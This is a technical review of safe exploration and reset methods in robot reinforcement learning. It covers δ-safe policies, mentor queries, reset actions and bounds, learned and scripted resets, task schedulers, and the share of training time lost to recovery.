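Moldovan and Abbeel describe what a robot knows in advance as a probability distribution over possible dynamics. They then restrict it to policies from which it could probably still get home. Somebody recalls the robot at a random time T, and some return policy must bring it from its state at that time, S_T, to its home state s₀ with enough probability:

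P( the robot reaches s₀, starting from S_T and following the return policy ) ≥ δ

The probability again accounts for the robot's uncertainty about its dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy that meets this condition *δ-safe*. They compare it to a novice who practises with a remote-controlled helicopter and keeps it low enough to land safely when switched off.

They also show why three simpler definitions fail. The simplest, a list of forbidden states, fails because whether a state is safe can depend on how often the robot visits it. If each step along a ledge carries a 1 per cent chance of falling, the robot has a 95 per cent chance of crossing a ledge five steps long, but less than a 1 per cent chance if the ledge takes 500 steps.

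Another definition would require only that some way back exists in every world the robot considers possible. This fails if the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, because a return policy has to work even when the robot cannot tell which world it is in.

The last of the three would use the average of the possible dynamics. Suppose a robot can drive down a ramp, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its motors are strong enough to climb back up. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb has a 50 per cent chance of success, so at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability 99.9 per cent, and with unlimited attempts success would be certain. In reality the motors are either strong enough every time or never, so the chance of getting back stays at 50 per cent however often the robot tries.

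Many *world models* in current robot learning, networks that predict what will happen after an action, are trained on squared error, which pulls their predictions towards the average outcome. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only this average prediction cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. More search or more frequent replanning does not fix the problem.

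Even with a full description of the possible dynamics, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return. They use the averaged dynamics but subtract a correction at every step:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

The sum runs over the next states s′, P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average. On the ramp, P is either 0 or 1 and p is 0.5 for both next states (the top and the bottom). Each contributes −0.25, so σ = −0.5. The bound v for a robot at the bottom then satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0. The probability of return is 1 under the averaged model, but the true probability is 0.5 and the bound is 0. The method would keep the robot off the ramp at any safety level above zero, which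 is safe but can be far too cautious.

In simulations, including exploration of Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods that ignore safety, and it could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. Dai objects that such methods need detailed knowledge of every possible environment, which learning is meant to make unnecessary. Dai also argues that this caution suits errors that cannot be repaired but is excessive where a person can restore the robot.

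A different kind of prior knowledge is a policy that the designer already knows to be safe. Kitamura and colleagues assume one that meets the constraint with a margin ξ to spare. Their algorithm runs this policy whenever it has too little data to be confident of the policy's safety. Otherwise it estimates rewards optimistically, which encourages exploration, and estimates safety pessimistically. With high probability, every policy it uses during training satisfies the constraint. After K episodes of H steps, its regret is of order

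(1/ξ) √(d⁵H⁸K)

where d is the number of features that describe states and actions. (In the previous section, d was the limit on cost.) Halving the safety margin doubles the bound. However, the constraint applies to an expected total, so a single episode can still go badly. The analysis also starts each episode from the same state, and on a physical robot something has to put it there.

### Warning signs near a trap

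A robot approaching a steep slope can often sense the ground getting steeper. If nearby states have similar consequences, a robot that takes small steps can detect danger before reaching it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes this similarity to let a simulated rover explore an unknown map. The rover starts from places known to be safe, predicts from its measurements which neighbouring places are safe, and moves to one only if it can also get back.

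Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study how far such warnings can help a learner that has nobody to ask. In each round the learner sees a situation x and chooses between doing nothing, which earns 0, and running an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The key assumption is that the reward r changes at a limited rate L:

| r(x) − r(x′) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

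For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 on a slope of 5 degrees, and the reward can fall by at most 0.1 per degree. Then it earns at least 0.2 at 8 degrees, and its reward cannot be negative below 10 degrees. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting where the data show that the policy does harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

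Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner needs caution, but that caution is not always enough. A learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no learner can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than time, because it has no safe place to start learning.

The puck on the table does not fit the assumption well. The robot can reach a puck one centimetre inside the edge as easily as one in the middle, but a puck one centimetre past the edge is on the floor. The reward falls abruptly, so experience near the edge gives no warning. A designer can add the distance to the edge to the robot's inputs, but must know beforehand that edges matter. Doing nothing must also be safe, which is often true for an arm on a table but not for a walking robot mid-stride.

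### Asking for help before acting

Someone who knows what is behind the two doors can solve the problem with one answer. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the learner a *mentor* who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current state. The environment can contain traps, and nobody resets the learner.

At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The program then looks for the most similar state in which the mentor chose that action. If even that state is too different from the current one, the learner asks for help and follows the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, with an occasional extra question to check that it is still learning correctly. Both the number of questions and the regret, here compared with the mentor, grow roughly as

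T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Since the exponent is below 1, the learner asks less and less often and its average loss goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible errors and no resets.

The formula also shows why the method is not ready for robots, as the paper acknowledges. The table omits constants and logarithms and sets T to one million steps, about five and a half hours at 50 steps a second.

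| Dimensions of the state | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 112 (the 2018 Minitaur) | 941,000 | 94% |

With the Minitaur's 112 inputs, a person would be steering nearly all the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions. The method also needs a reliable measure of how similar two states are, which is a hard problem.

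### Resets as an action with a price

A robot can also get help after it makes a mistake. Sharma and colleagues extend their framework with an action that calls for help. Each call uses part of a fixed budget, and training ends when the budget runs out.

Dai develops a similar idea into a *reset-equipped* decision process. It adds one action, RESET, which always takes the robot to a fixed initial state and earns no reward. The trap behind the door is then no longer permanent. A robot that chooses the wrong door spends one step entering, one discovering that it earns nothing, one resetting and one entering the other door. It loses three steps of reward compared with a robot that chose correctly at first, no matter how long it goes on working, so regret falls from T/2 to a small constant.

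In this calculation a reset takes one step, or 20 milliseconds at 50 steps a second, whereas a person may need several minutes to reset a physical robot. Scoring by regret alone would therefore favour a learner that constantly called for help. Dai scores each learner by both its regret and the number of resets it has used.

Dai assumes that the best long-run average reward from the initial state is the same with and without the RESET action. The benchmark for comparing learners is then a policy that earns this reward without ever resetting, as a robot will have to once it is in use. Without this assumption, the best policy might depend on regular resets, as with a machine that works best when serviced weekly, and the designer would have to decide how much reward a reset is worth.

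Dai tested the idea by modifying UCRL2, an algorithm that treats poorly understood actions as if they were as good as the data allow. Unmodified, UCRL2 would treat RESET the same way and try it in many states to learn its effects. The modified version, Reset-UCRL, is given the exact effects of RESET, so it doesn't need to explore that action. In a small numerical experiment, Reset-UCRL earned more reward and used fewer resets than two versions of UCRL2. It never reset in the part of the environment with the highest reward. Dai describes these results as preliminary, and the published curves show typical runs with a single random seed.

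### A bound on the number of resets

Nguyen and Cheng (2023) prove a limit on both numbers in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*. Their learner practises for K episodes of H steps. Each episode starts where the last one ended, unless the robot entered a state that needs a reset. If it did, it earns no more reward in that episode, and the next one starts wherever the reset puts it. An episode therefore contains at most one reset. The learner does not know beforehand which states need a reset.

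One approach treats a reset as a constraint violation with a cost of 1 and sets the limit on expected cost to zero. Every episode is then a constrained Markov decision process with the same dynamics but a different starting state. In general, the best policy from one starting state can break the limit from another, but with a limit of exactly zero, one policy works for all of them. It is found by removing, in each state, every action that makes a reset more likely than it has to be, then choosing the most rewarding policy from the actions that remain. Neither step depends on where the episode began.

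The algorithm searches for that policy through a game between two players, which extends the Lagrangian method. One player sets a price λ for a reset, which can differ between starting states, and the other chooses the policy π. In an episode that starts in s, the game is about the quantity

V_r(s) − λ(s) V_c(s)

where V_r is the expected reward of π and V_c is the probability that it leads to a reset. Each episode has three steps:

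1. The policy player looks at the current price and chooses a policy to make the quantity large. It uses optimistic estimates of both reward and reset probability, so that it explores.
2. The robot runs the policy for H steps or until it needs a reset.
3. The price player raises the price for that starting state if the estimated reset probability was above zero, up to a fixed cap.

Each player has a regret of its own, measured against a fixed strategy. Nguyen and Cheng prove that the sum of the two limits both the reward the robot loses and the number of resets it needs. If both players learn to play well, the robot learns to do its task without help. For environments whose transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in d known features, both totals are at most of order

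√(d³H⁴K)

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the cap on the price. Because the total grows with the square root of K, four times as many episodes lead to at most twice as many resets, and the bound on resets per episode halves.

The bound is too loose to predict how a real robot will behave. With d = H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes √(10⁷K), even though ten steps take only 0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second.

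| Episodes | Bound on total resets | Bound per episode | Time in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10 | 5.6 hours |
| 10 million | 10 million | 1 | 23 days |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 0.1 | 6 years |
| 100 billion | 1 billion | 0.01 | 630 years |

An episode can contain at most one reset, so the bound is uninformative until the robot has completed about ten million episodes. Longer episodes delay this much further. With the Minitaur's 500 steps per episode and still only ten features, the bound would fall below one reset per episode after roughly 20 million years of walking. The actual robot learned to walk in 400 episodes. The bound covers the worst environment that fits the assumptions, and its practical value is in showing that the rate of resets can fall to zero at all.

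The newer theory changes the assumptions more than it improves these numbers. Kitamura and colleagues allow no violating policies during training, but their bound is larger. With the same d and H and a safety margin of 1, it falls below the greatest possible loss of reward only after 100 billion episodes, compared with 100,000 for Nguyen and Cheng's bound on regret.

Nguyen and Cheng's result assumes that some policy avoids resets from every state in which an episode starts. Assuming this only for the first episode is not enough. In their counterexample, some actions in the first episode lead to a reset, and the learner cannot know which. The reset puts the robot in a state where every action leads straight to another reset, so one early mistake causes a reset in every later episode. If the learner makes that mistake with probability q, the expected number of resets over K episodes is about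 qK. On hardware, this would happen if a person kept standing a fallen robot back up on a patch of ice. Nguyen and Cheng consider the assumption reasonable because people normally put a robot back where it can continue.

Requiring the probability of a reset to be exactly zero sets a harder standard for a physical robot to meet. Moldovan and Abbeel adopted their safety level δ because there is usually a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. If even the best possible gait falls and needs help once in 1,000 episodes, a million episodes will lead to about 1,000 resets, and learning can remove only the resets beyond those.

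## Hard resets and robots that learn to reset themselves

In laboratories, a person has usually stood a fallen robot back up, though researchers have tried to hand the job to the robot itself or to a second machine. Who does it makes no difference to a mathematical bound. Researchers use the word "reset" for several different events, which are easy to confuse because a simulator handles most of them with one function call.

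### Events that go by the name of reset

| Event | What changes | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The episode is over | The robot has failed or succeeded |
| Truncation | The episode is over | Time has run out |
| Hard reset | The robot or its surroundings return to a usable state | A person or an outside machine |
| Scripted reset | The same | The robot, running a routine that an engineer wrote |
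| Learned reset | The same | The robot, using a policy it has learned |
| Re-initialization | The networks lose what they have learned | The training program |

If time runs out while a robot is walking well, it can start the next episode from wherever it is, without a reset. A robot can also need a hard reset in the middle of an episode. In a simulated pushing task that Eysenbach and colleagues used, an arm can knock a puck out of its workspace. That episode and later ones still run, but the arm learns nothing until somebody returns the puck.

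In *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, the arm returns to its standard pose by itself between tasks. Only putting the objects back counts as a scene reset, because on real hardware a person would have to do it.

The difference between termination and truncation affects what the critic learns. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the programming interface described earlier, explains this with a race car. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the car gets no penalty for driving in a way that would make it crash just beyond the line. If the episode is truncated there because time has run out, the critic's value estimate includes the crash that would follow, so the car learns to cross the line in a way that would let it keep driving.

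The critic's target is only the last reward r when an episode ends in a fall, but remains r + γQ(s′, a′) when it ends at a time limit. The trained Minitaur gained 6.4 millimetres a step, so steady walking was worth 0.64 at γ = 0.99. Treating the ten-second limit as a fall would set the target for the last step to 0.0064, a hundredth of the correct value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this mistake in a small grid world with two goals. The learner that cut off its estimates at the time limit failed to find the best policy for unlimited time.

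Re-initialization happens entirely in software. The training program replaces some or all of the learned network weights with random ones and keeps the replay buffer, so the networks can learn again from stored data. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain that this is meant to counter overfitting. Early experiences have been in the buffer longest, so training draws on them most often and the networks can overfit to them.

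Performance collapses right after a learner's weights are re-initialized. On a walking robot, this would probably cause a series of falls, which could lead to hard resets. Kim and colleagues train several copies of the learner and re-initialize them in turn. Each copy proposes an action, and the program picks one at random, favouring those with a high estimated value. The estimates come from the copy that has gone longest without a re-initialization, so the program is unlikely to pick an action from a copy that was just re-initialized. In simulation, this method led to fewer constraint violations than re-initializing a single learner.

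### Learning the way back along with the task

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies at once. The forward policy learns the task from the usual reward. The reset policy controls the same motors, but its reward is high in states that resemble the starting position. For a walking robot, that includes standing upright, and for the pushing arm, it means having the puck near where it started. The algorithm is off-policy, so the two policies can share their experience.

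One round of training goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The reset policy's critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reward that the reset policy could expect if the robot took this action.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the program makes an *early abort*. The robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise the robot acts and the task policy proposes its next action.
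4. After an abort, or when the task policy has used up its steps, the reset policy tries to return to a starting state within a fixed number of steps.
5. If none of the last N attempts has reached such a state, the program asks for a hard reset.

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset without discounting is the probability of getting back. Discounting lowers the value of slow returns. With γ = 0.99, a return that is certain to succeed but takes 100 steps has a value of only 0.37, so a threshold of 0.4 would block it as unsafe.

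In the tasks with simulated robots, the reward at every step lies between 0 and 1, so Q_reset can approach 100. The usual threshold was 10, which cannot distinguish a slow return from a risky one. Suppose for simplicity that the reset policy earns 0 until the robot is back and 1 per step from then on. The threshold then permits both a certain return that takes up to 229 steps and an immediate return that has a 10 per cent chance of success and otherwise never succeeds.

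This restriction loosens as the robot learns, unlike a fixed tilt limit. When the reset policy gets better at returning from a region, Q_reset rises there and the task policy may explore further. The method needs at least one state where the task is fully accomplished and from which the robot can return.

N determines how soon the robot gets help. With N = 1, a person comes after every failed return, even if the robot would have managed on the next try. A large N avoids those visits, but a stuck robot then wastes several more rounds before help comes.

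All of this depends on Q_reset, and a single network can be badly wrong about states it has never seen. The program therefore trains an ensemble, usually of 20 networks, that start from different random weights. There are three rules for combining their estimates:

- An optimistic abort happens only if every estimate is below Q_min.
- A realist abort happens if the average is below Q_min.
- A pessimistic abort happens if any estimate is below Q_min.

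Suppose five networks give an action 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.4. The average is 0.34, so the realist and pessimistic rules stop the robot and the optimistic rule lets it continue.

### What the learned reset achieved in simulation

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In a grid world with trap squares that the learner could not leave, most aborts happened beside the starting square, where one wrong move led into a trap. A harder version had two goals, one of which was a trap. Both gave the same reward, but early aborts kept the task policy away from the trap.

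The robot tasks included the pushing arm and a "cheetah", a two-legged runner on a 14-metre cliff that it could jump off. The table compares hard resets in different settings.

| Task | Comparison | Hard resets | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Q_min of 0.4 instead of 0 | 78% fewer | no more steps to solve the task |
| Pusher | learned reset (N = 2) instead of a hard reset after every episode | half as many | slower at first, same final reward |
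| Pusher | higher threshold (Q_min = 80) | 33% fewer | nearly the same reward |
| Pusher | four attempts instead of one | 60% fewer | reward less than 25% lower |
| Cheetah | learned reset (N = 2) instead of a hard reset after every episode | about a tenth as many | higher final reward |
| Cheetah | more attempts before a hard reset | almost none | same reward |

With a single attempt, the pusher needed 64 per cent fewer hard resets than with conventional training, and with four attempts it needed about 86 per cent fewer. The cheetah also earned more reward, because early aborts kept it from spending its practice time at the bottom of the cliff.

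The grid-world figure is a median over ten runs. The figures for the pusher and the cheetah are medians over five, excluding any run that did not solve the task. According to the paper, every run solved the task in most experiments. Still, excluding failed runs would make a method that sometimes explores too little look better than it is.

In the grid world, when Q_min was high, learners that used the realist or pessimistic rule explored too little and failed to solve the task. Only those that used the optimistic rule explored efficiently. The likely reason is that when the program blocks an action because the way back looks doubtful, the robot never tries the way back, and the critic gets no data that could correct its low estimate. In the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but using an ensemble mattered on the pusher, where a single network failed to learn the task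 and still needed many hard resets.

A learned reset can also help in tasks where nothing can go wrong. In one task, the robot has to catch a ball in a cup. A learner without resets caught the ball once and kept it in the cup, since that earned the most reward, so it never learned to catch a ball hanging below the cup. A reset policy that let the ball drop again allowed the robot to practise the catch.

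In another task, the designers wanted a policy that could put a peg into a hole. They made this the reset policy's job, and the task policy had to pull the peg out. At first, early aborts kept the peg close to the hole. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and the peg started further away, so insertion became harder at about the pace of learning. A learner that practised only insertion, with a hard reset after every episode, never solved the task.

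Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can learn to avoid a danger only after that danger, or a similar one, has led to a hard reset. The two identical doors from the previous section show why every such method has this limitation. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach, so Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. On a real robot, it is also harder to tell whether a reset has worked, because the robot has to rely on noisy sensors, whereas the simulator supplied exact positions.

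### A learned reset that did not help

Nine years later, a learned reset did much worse in tests by Wu and colleagues. They trained *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A simulated arm had to put objects on receptacles in tasks of 80 steps each. With a scene reset before every task, two models succeeded in 65 per cent of tasks. With a reset only every 32 tasks, they succeeded in 0 and 2 per cent, because objects drifted apart and eventually fell off the table or moved out of reach.

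Moving the arm back to its standard pose before each task raised the success rate of one model, SpatialVLA, by 10 percentage points, to 14 per cent. Most of the demonstrations the model had originally learned from began in such a pose. Wu and colleagues then added a learned reset, modelled on the 2017 method, by training SpatialVLA to put each object back on a valid part of the table. The learned reset did no better than resetting the scene at fixed intervals.

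A short program checked before each task whether an object had fallen or was out of reach, and reset the scene if so. This raised success from 14 to 64 per cent. The program also outperformed the other methods when each had a budget of 1,000 resets, so its advantage did not come only from using more of them. The timing of resets also mattered, and SpatialVLA reached 40 per cent when the scene was reset every four tasks early in training and every 32 tasks later.

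Wu and colleagues say the learned reset failed because putting an object back is about as hard to learn as the original task, and because the robot can lose objects while practising it. Their training loop also handles resets only between tasks, so it lacks the early abort that kept the robot out of trouble in the 2017 experiments while the reset policy was still poor. Their own check also has a weakness, since it reads object positions directly from the simulator and a physical robot would need a camera-based detector.

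### Tasks that reset one another

In the 2018 Minitaur experiment, the most frequent hard reset was carrying the robot back when it ran out of floor. Ha and colleagues removed the need for this by training a separate policy for each direction of movement, so a robot that had walked to the far end of the room could practise walking back.

At the start of each attempt, a *scheduler* selects the task whose direction points from the robot towards the centre of the training area. With two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, the robot practises walking backwards when the centre is behind it. Simply alternating between the tasks would not be enough to keep the robot in the area, because one gait may improve faster and carry it further on each attempt.

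The scheduler assumes that every task has a counterpart in the opposite direction and that even a half-trained policy moves the robot roughly the right way. The second assumption held quite early, since the Minitaur usually moved at least a centimetre in the desired direction after 10 to 20 attempts. If the robot still approaches the edge, the program ends the attempt early. Since the robot has not fallen, the critic's target still includes expected future rewards, as it would at a time limit.

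The scheduler does nothing about falls, which is why Ha and colleagues added the limits on tilt. They measure the remaining margin as

f = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

and require its expected value to be at least zero at every time step. A robot pitched forward by 10 degrees and rolled by 12 has a margin of 5 degrees. A second critic estimates this margin in the same way that the first estimates reward, and a Lagrangian multiplier sets how much weight it gets.

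The constraint applies to an average, so it cannot rule out falls. A level robot has a margin of 15 degrees, and a robot lying on its side, at 90 degrees of roll, has a margin of −60 degrees. Four level robots and one on its side average zero, so in principle a policy could meet the constraint at a given time step even if the robot had fallen in one attempt out of five.

Ha and colleagues ran the comparison in simulation to count falls without wearing out the robot. The learner fell about 40 times with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty led to even fewer falls when its weight was well tuned, but a weight a hundred times larger made the learner too cautious to earn a good reward. Finding the right weight takes repeated training runs, and each run would add falls on hardware. The scheduler, also in simulation, cut the number of times the robot left the training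 area to 5–10 per cent of the number for a single task.

On the real Minitaur, the system learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half, in a 5 by 2 metre area. Two of three runs on flat ground needed no manual resets. The third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner. The 2018 method had needed hundreds of resets in a single run to learn one gait. The new system also used about 60,000 steps per gait instead of 160,000, but Ha and colleagues attribute this to updating the networks at every step, not to the scheduler.

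More difficult surfaces again required some manual resets. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices, and needed 20 to 30 manual resets. The resets were mostly due to the smaller areas, as the mattress measured only 1.85 by 1.3 metres.

Even the runs without manual resets relied on a lot of engineering. The robot depended on its stand-up routine, which was easy to write only because a Minitaur's body is simple. The robot kept getting tangled in its cables, so the team hung them from a swinging rod 2.5 metres above the floor. A filter smoothed the motor commands to reduce wear.

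In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) replaced the fixed list of directions with a growing collection of different gaits for a six-legged robot. A learned model predicts where each new gait would take the robot. The program discards gaits predicted to end in a danger zone and chooses the most useful of the rest. If the robot enters a danger zone anyway, it uses a gait it already knows to get out. This gives the robot many more ways back than a pair of opposite tasks does, but the method needs a map of the danger zones.

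The idea also suits robot hands and arms, because putting an object down sets up the next attempt to pick it up. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) cites an earlier project in which a dexterous hand trained for over 60 hours without human resets because its tasks reset one another.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses the current scene to choose a robot arm's next task. The arm has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. After each attempt, a general-purpose AI model uses a camera image to list the tasks that are currently possible. The program weights each of these by the robot's recent failure rate, so that it practises its weaker tasks more often. For example, the only possible tasks might be taking a cube out of a bowl, with a recent success rate of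 80 per cent, and opening the drawer, with a rate of 40 per cent. Their weights are then 0.2 and 0.6, and the robot practises with the drawer three times out of four.

In one six-hour run, the arm completed 456 episodes and needed a person 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. Twenty-one of the interventions were needed because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose, seven because it could not separate objects that had become stuck together, and only two because an object was out of reach. Most of these states were probably not strictly irreversible, since a more skilful policy might have picked the object up. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to situations that the robot's training data hardly covered.

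Across five runs, training raised the average success rate from 55 to 71.9 per cent. The robot started with a pretrained model that the team had fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. Without any skill at the tasks, it could not have produced usable starting points for itself. The method also only works for tasks that leave the scene fit for another task, which excludes jobs such as cutting or gluing.

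### An arm that holds, catches and lifts a humanoid

Walking in the opposite direction does not help a humanoid that falls at almost every step. In the system by Hu and colleagues, a second robot assists the learner, a 3.4-kilogram humanoid called ToddlerBot that is 56 centimetres tall. The second robot is an industrial arm with a force sensor, and four elastic ropes connect it to ToddlerBot's shoulders. ToddlerBot walks on a treadmill to stay within the arm's reach.

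During an attempt, the arm yields horizontally to follow the humanoid's movements while helping to hold it upright. The ropes stretch, so a stumble does not end in a sudden jerk. After a failed attempt, the arm lifts the humanoid into position for the next one. Over the course of training, the arm moves down two centimetres, which reduces its support to almost nothing.

The arm and the treadmill also supply the reward. A robot on a treadmill stays in nearly the same place, so its walking speed is hard to measure directly. The treadmill adjusts its own speed to the pull on the ropes and the tilt of the torso, and the program uses the treadmill's speed v in

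r = exp( −100 (v − v_target)² )

which is 1 at the target speed and falls to 0.37 when the robot is 0.1 metres per second too fast or too slow.

Hu and colleagues first trained a walking policy in simulation. On hardware they adjusted only a set of numbers in the policy that represent the physical properties of the robot and its surroundings. After 20 minutes of training on the treadmill, the humanoid walked about twice as fast as it had with the original policy. In a test at 0.15 metres per second, the vertical force on the supporting arm was 1.0 newton, compared with 3.7 newtons without the extra training. The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so after the training it carried nearly all of its own weight.

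An arm that stayed in one place often dragged the humanoid backwards, as a fixed safety frame would. If the arm stayed high throughout, the humanoid learned to rely on the ropes, and its performance collapsed when the arm was lowered for the test. If the arm stayed low from the start, the humanoid fell so often that it learned slowly from poor data. A robot with good support for resets can thus learn the wrong skill unless that support is gradually withdrawn. These comparisons rest on three runs each.

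In a second experiment, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned from scratch to swing by moving its legs, which took 15 minutes of practice on the real robot. It learned fastest when the arm moved in time with the swing during the middle phase of training and kept still before and after. Hu and colleagues conclude that the arm's movement helped the critic learn what a good swing looks like, so the policy could reach one quickly afterwards.

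The station suits a small robot because its arm can carry five kilograms. A full-sized humanoid would need a much stronger arm or a crane. Engineers also still have to plan the sequence of support by hand for every new task.

### Resets written as code

If an engineer can describe the starting position exactly, the robot may not need to learn how to reach it. In *ReBound* (2026), a vehicle learns to drive fast, and a fixed controller takes over after a collision. The controller uses a model of the vehicle to compare many possible movements and find a way out. The learned policy regains control only after a set number of steps without another collision, which keeps control from switching back and forth between the two. The robot arm in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers even more simply. If it gets stuck near an object, it replays part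 of a recorded demonstration until it is back in a useful position.

Someone normally has to write a reset routine for every task. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI models that write and run programs do most of this work. People give feedback on the resets during an initial phase and record a few minutes of successes and failures. After that, the code for resets and for judging success stays fixed while the AI models work on the robot's policy.

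Inserting a graphics card into a computer's motherboard shows how much a reset can involve. After a successful attempt the card is in its slot, and the robot has to get it out again:

1. An image-recognition program finds the motherboard, the slot and the card, and the code estimates the card's position in three dimensions.
2. One of the two arms grips the card and pulls it out. The code checks the torque of the gripper's motor to see whether the card is slipping.
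3. A motion planner finds a path without collisions, and the arms carry the card to a waiting position.

The reset code can also detect a failed step and retry it. When the task is to insert thin pins into holes, the reset code has the robot pick up a pin and hold it above the hole. This skips the easy part of the task, so the robot spends its practice time on the insertion.

The robot must also check that such a reset has worked. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that if a failed reset goes unnoticed, the next attempt starts from the wrong state and enters the training data under the wrong label. Checking can take as much work as the movement. The code by Xiao and colleagues compares two camera views to tell whether a cable tie is fastened, because in a single view a loose strap can look as if it has passed through the head of the tie. The check takes under 150 milliseconds,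 so the code can judge an attempt in progress.

The hardware has to tolerate mistakes, because the eight stations run unattended. The grippers close with limited force, so a bad grip usually stalls the motor rather than breaking a part. If an arm leaves its permitted region, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins.

With this set-up, the models learned a nearly perfect policy for inserting pins in a little over an hour and a half on one station, and in about 40 minutes on eight. The system reached 99 per cent success on its best tasks, but success here means completing the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44 per cent success rate on each would be enough to produce that result. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a failed try is part of the skill, since the robot has seen what went wrong and can correct it. Retrying also reduces the number of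 resets, because the robot carries on from wherever the failed try left it.

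## Idle time, the cost of recovery and when to ask for help

A robot that retries after a failed attempt avoids a reset, but retrying takes time and cannot succeed from some states. Calling a person also takes time and interrupts what they were doing. The better choice depends on how long recovery takes, what it costs and how likely the next attempt is to work.

### The stages of recovery

The robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes after a failure, and a robot can achieve one without the next. *Safe-state recovery* removes any immediate danger, *task recovery* restores conditions in which the robot can reach its goal, and *task resumption* continues the work.

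Stopping does not always make a robot safe. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and an arm that loses power may drop its load.

A safe robot may still be unable to finish its task. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that closed its gripper but missed the ring it was meant to pick up. An automatic correction returned the arm to the path of a recorded demonstration but left the gripper closed, so the arm moved on to the target without the ring. To recover, the robot would have had to open the gripper and try the grasp again.

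A robot can fail when it resumes a task even if the robot and its surroundings are in order. *Practice Is Not Free*, by Telrandhe and Sharma, describes a policy for placing a cube in a tray that succeeded when run on its own but failed all five attempts in continuous practice. It failed because each attempt started where the last one had ended, while every demonstration had started from the same home pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts solved the problem and added about five seconds to each attempt.

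Help may also make a policy perform worse. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, studied simulated cars that could spend up to 70 per cent of an episode stuck. Adding a rule that reversed a stuck car lowered the reward in all three driving scenarios. They attribute this to the policy not having trained with such interventions, and their remedy is to train it with the rule in place.

### How much time is left for learning

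If a robot runs for m seconds on average between failures, and recovery takes D seconds, the share of time in which it can gather useful experience is

m / (m + D)

Engineers calculate the availability of a machine in the same way.

Suppose D is 12 seconds, roughly the time Ha and colleagues' Minitaur robot needed to stand up, and each attempt lasts 10 seconds. If every attempt fails, m is 10 seconds and the useful share is 45 per cent. If one attempt in ten fails, m is 100 seconds and the share is 89 per cent. The table adds two longer recovery times for cases where a person has to help.

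| Attempts that fail | D = 12 seconds | D = 1 minute | D = 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| every one | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 63% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 94% | 77% |

The share of useful time depends only on the ratio of the time between failures, m, to the recovery time, D, so halving D gains as much as doubling m. Both help most when failures are frequent. With 12-second resets, cutting failures from every attempt to one in ten nearly doubles the useful time, while cutting them further to one in a hundred adds only another 11 per cent.

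These figures are optimistic, because a fall usually cuts an attempt short. If the robot fell three seconds into every attempt, the share would be 20 per cent instead of 45. D must also include the time before anyone notices the failure. If a robot lies on the floor for ten minutes before someone notices, it hardly matters whether standing up takes 12 seconds or 30.

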